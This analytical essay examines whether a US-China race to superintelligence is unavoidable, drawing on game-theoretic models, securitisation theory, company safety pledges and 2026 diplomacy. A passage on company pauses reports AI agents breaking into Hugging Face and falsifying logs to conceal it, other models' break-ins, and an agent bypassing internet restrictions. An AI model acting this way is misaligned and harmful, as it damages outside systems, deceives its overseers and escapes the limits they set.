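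In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which had not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build a fuller model around this comparison. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Catastrophe is worth −*C* to both sides. By their formulas, for two equally capable states that are fairly sure what winning requires, the game is a race when *C* is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

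In this model, uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier, because doubt about whether a sprint would succeed is a reason not to start one. When two equally matched states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. With twice as much uncertainty, its chance rises only to 68 per cent, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Copeland and Mearsheimer treat uncertainty as a reason to compete, but they mean uncertainty about a rival's intentions.

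A large lead does not necessarily calm the rivalry. In one of the four situations that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leader pauses for safety and the state behind overtakes it. The simpler game shows another problem with Aschenbrenner's argument. If a lead makes racing safer and lowers the leader's risk to 10 per cent, racing against a restrained rival is worth 4.5, so the leader is again tempted to race. A rival that expects this will race too, even at a risk of 40 per cent, because racing is worth 1.2 to it and restraint is worth 0. The leader can then no longer safely take its time.

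### The technology and what people believe about it

Some of these difficulties come from the technology itself. One model can serve many purposes, thieves can copy it, and outsiders can see a large data centre more easily than they can see what happens inside it. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a competition over AI makes an existing territorial dispute more dangerous. Governments can ease some of these problems, such as by building chip factories elsewhere, but not by thinking differently about them.

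The claim that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage is a forecast. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Spies might also keep any lead short. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI improves gradually, rivals will have time to keep up. But if a government believes the forecast, it will race to build superintelligence first and give its rival cause for alarm, whether or not the forecast is right.

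Aschenbrenner presents his story as a forecast. *Against Aschenbrenner* mainly objects that the story is "performative", meaning that it helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why states had failed to deal with threats to all of humanity. He found that leaders kept treating these threats as matters of national security, which called for military strength, when they could have treated them as dangers to everyone. This is securitisation in the Copenhagen School's sense, with the nation rather than humanity as the thing to be protected.

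The complaint is strongest if a lead would not be decisive, because most of the harm would then come from the belief that it would be. If a lead would disarm a nuclear power, governments would probably discover this for themselves, and milder language would only delay the problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival's data centres, but also less likely to guard against losing control of their own systems.

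A government can also misjudge a rival by overlooking its own influence on what the rival does. In an illustration by Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will therefore build it. But the 20 per cent, unlike the engineering estimate of 10 per cent, depends partly on what the United States does. If American restraint and mutual inspection brought it below 10 per cent, the same government would do better to hold back.

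How leaders rank defeat against catastrophe depends on their values as well as their beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race would accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought that anything above a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. In the game above, a government that ranks defeat and catastrophe equally would race at a risk of 19 per cent, more than 60,000 times Compton's limit, even if certain that its rival would hold back.

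## How much of the race for advanced AI is a matter of choice?

Governments and technology companies have described AI as a race for years. In 2026 some of them also paused their work, called for a slower pace or opened talks with a rival. If actors behave differently under similar pressure, the pressure alone did not determine what they did. The comparison is rough, because no two companies or governments are in quite the same position, and one that holds back may have less to lose by doing so.

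### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. In July 2017 China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that leaders who believed in a race would lose patience with careful discussion of how to use the technology, and that their words would push others into racing. A real race would tempt developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Any winner would hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

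Something similar had happened with nuclear missiles. In the presidential campaign of 1960, John F. Kennedy said the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only about 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Kennedy's administration still ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand long-range missiles. The Soviet programme was real, and the Cuban crisis gave Moscow another reason to build, but American leaders had begun their build-up in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

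Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), when American companies and officials were openly discussing a race with China to superintelligence. He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state drive to reach it first, and that Americans could create such a drive by acting as if it existed. The word "fiction" fits the narrower claim that Beijing is rushing to build a superintelligence to dominate everyone else better than it fits the broader idea of a race. It would be the wrong word for the commercial contest, since Chinese and American companies plainly compete.

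### Who calls the race unavoidable, and who gains

In the United States, some of the people who presented AI as a matter of national survival came from the industry. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in its *Final Report* (2021) that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, and in July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. This comes close to securitisation as the Copenhagen School describes it, with the chip controls as the exceptional measure. Governments have long controlled exports with military uses, but these controls covered a product that much ordinary business also depends on.

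In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argued that China's central government spoke of AI as a security matter mainly to mobilise its own local officials, companies, scholars and citizens. Old anxieties about falling behind foreign powers in technology made the message persuasive. Zeng thought this approach could backfire by turning China's AI industry inwards.

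People abroad also hear the speeches each government makes to its own people, and to them the speeches sound like threats. On 13 November 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should widen their cooperation on AI and oppose the excessive use of "securitisation", according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Wang was using the academics' term to make a diplomatic complaint, which also applies to his own government if Zeng is right.

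American companies have used the race to justify requests for things they wanted anyway. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the US government to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works and to shield them from differing state laws, warning that China would otherwise gain the advantage. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had contracts with the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war".

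Politicians can use it in the same way. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters of both parties showed their opposition to unlimited building of data centres. Trump later defended the centres at a press conference, saying that if they were not in the United States, somebody else would have them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He made a similar point about chips, saying that China would make its own if American companies did not sell them. He thus used the claim that China will go ahead regardless to argue both for building more at home and for selling to China. Hawks in Washington use the same race as a reason to sell China nothing, so the premise cannot be what decides between the two policies.

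None of this shows that the race is imaginary. Arms makers profited from British rearmament in the 1930s, but Germany was still dangerous. People who call for a slower pace may gain as well, since a company in the lead would benefit from an agreement that preserved the current ranking.

People also change their minds while their interests stay much the same. Later in 2025 Alexandr Wang helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that an American bid for sole control would invite sabotage, and he then became Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay on the danger of losing control of superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he urged researchers to leave the "default path". The essay does not commit Meta to anything, but Wang evidently believes that other paths exist.

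### What China's government wants

Beijing's published plans focus mainly on getting AI widely used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The guidelines set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo in April that AI should be strongly oriented towards applications. Neither the programme nor the speech made superintelligence the goal. Chinese companies also give many of their models away, which makes more sense for a country that wants everybody to use AI than for one that expects a single secret model to decide the future.

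The companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his aim is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Local governments' aims are less clear. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Translating it as AGI makes a fairly ordinary industrial policy look like a bid for AGI.

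Spending is better evidence of a race than speeches are, because it is harder to fake. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, in computing and AI over three years. Amazon expected to spend about 100 billion dollars in 2025 alone, most of it on AI. On these figures, China's companies were not racing at anything like the American pace. But American export controls limited the chips they could buy, and so how much they could spend on them. Their lower spending is therefore weak evidence of what China would do without the controls.

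China has also worked hard to get around the controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, as Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports. That shows strong demand for computing power but not what the power is for, because a country that wanted AI in every factory and hospital would also need a lot of it.

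Those who think the race is real need not prove that China has a secret plan. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council thinks China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can. A country that had put AI into its whole economy would also find it much easier to switch to a race for superintelligence later. No plan published in 2025 can rule this out, which is Copeland's point about future intentions.

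On balance, the evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the aims the Chinese government had stated by 2025, and it agrees with the more recent judgement of Rendall and colleagues. It cannot show whether the government does not want to race or is not yet able to. The United States would still be making a choice if it treated these two possibilities as the same.

### Companies that held back

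The clearest sign of pressure in 2026 came from Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

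A simplified comparison of two companies with inadequate safeguards, each bound by the same pledge, shows why the new condition matters more than it may seem.

| Pledge | The two are level | One is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause whenever safeguards fall short** | Both pause | Both pause |
| **Pause only with a significant lead** | Neither pauses | Only the leader pauses |
| **Pause if the other pauses too** | Both can pause | Both can pause |

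The pledge in the first row is safe for everyone if all companies keep it, but a company that keeps it is exposed to one that doesn't. If every company adopted the second pledge, none would stop in a close race, which is when haste is most dangerous. The third avoids both problems if each company can check what the others are doing. Competition may have made Anthropic's old promise hard to keep, but Anthropic could still choose which promise to replace it with.

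By the summer, companies were pausing some training anyway. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had discovered break-ins by its own models, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

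In September OpenAI went further and stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, after an agent got round its internet restrictions on the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model.

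These pauses show that a leading company can sometimes stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that it could stop for long. Each followed an embarrassing failure, and the companies were also under pressure to pause, because carrying on as before might have led to lawsuits, investigations or worse accidents. OpenAI's August pause lasted weeks, and a company that is ahead loses little in that time. The policy Anthropic adopted in February would allow a similar pause.

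An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A joint pledge to pause would need verification, which evaluators inside each company could provide.

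Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Heads of companies in the same market, with the same American rivals and the same fear of China, therefore disagreed about what to do. However, their companies' competitive positions differed, and a company trying to catch up has more to lose from a shared limit on the pace of development.

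American companies also differ from states because they have a government above them, a difference that talk of an AI race tends to hide. Congress could impose the same pace on all of them and punish any that cheated, so anarchy cannot explain why they race one another. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to go much further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. Trump has instead promised never to stifle AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and in November he repeated that the United States opposed anything "to control or stifle" the technology.

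The usual defence of leaving American AI companies unrestrained is that restraining them would hand the lead to China. This argument has some force, since no authority can bind both countries. But it depends on how China would respond to American restraint, which the two governments had begun to discuss.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Four months later, the two governments got a little further. China's Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) describes a first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, under Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November.

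The two presidents spoke about AI very differently. During his White House visit on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting what his officials were discussing in private. The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). If leaders' words simply followed from their countries' positions, we would expect the government that thinks it is behind to sound more eager to race.

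Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident of an American lead. If Chan is right, Trump may become less willing to talk as China catches up. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. McGuire likewise thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow.

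The incident channel addresses a real dilemma of interpretation. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if American agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that this was not an attack. A call from Washington would prove little by itself, but its timing may reveal more. A government that reports an intrusion before the victim notices gives up the surprise that a deliberate attack depends on, so early warning works as a costly signal.

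A hypothetical example shows the value and a danger of a channel for early warning of accidental intrusions. Suppose that 80 of 100 intrusions are accidents and 20 are attacks. Without a channel, an intrusion has an 80 per cent chance of being an accident. Now suppose that the responsible government gives early warning of 60 of the accidents, and that attackers give a false warning twice. The chance of an accident rises to 97 per cent (60 of 62) for intrusions with a warning. It falls to 53 per cent (20 of 38) for those without one, so once early warning is normal, an accident without a warning is easier to mistake for an attack.

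A government can only warn of accidents it knows about. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that they were probably responsible. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The social media account 玉渊谭天, which has links to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, including how quickly each side should report and what should happen if one fails to do so. A US government that refuses to regulate its companies would find it hard to keep such an agreement.

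In a speech on 10 November, Bessent also said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri made a more demanding proposal in a Chinese opinion article, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggesting that the dialogue turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Better testing would protect both countries, but by itself it might not slow them down, because in the earlier example a lower risk of catastrophe made racing more attractive.

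### After Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must always take part in major military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The article adds that Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would cover a much wider range of military operations.

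*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the rule would work. It could require a commander to approve every strike, or only the whole operation once at the start. Outsiders could hardly check either version, since a missile looks the same whether or not a person approved its target. The side that leaves the decision to machines can also act faster, and Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on the machine's advice. Because the promise is easy to make and hard to keep, it is a poor signal in Kydd's terms.

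Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". Still, he had been reluctant to add guardrails in September. Neither anarchy nor the rivalry with China had changed in those two months, but Trump's political position had. His party had lost the midterm elections, and a series of technology failures had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Domestic pressure can evidently move a president towards restraint as well as away from it.

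The same month, the United States also imposed sweeping new limits on China's access to advanced chips, covering both the rented data centres and the smuggling. The limits came after the election defeat, which strengthened the hawks. China threatened countermeasures, saying the rules broke the understandings between the two presidents. Yet on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where manufacturers need them for chips and weapons.

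China therefore did not answer the American step in kind, although the spiral model predicts that it would. Xi had his own reasons for calm, because a party congress was due in 2027 and a purge of his senior officials was under way. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry called the policy patience and said that China still had many options, so the restraint may not last.

US and Chinese officials were due to hold their next AI dialogue on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, but it is unconfirmed whether they did. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The guardrails are still undefined, and the chip restrictions remain in force.
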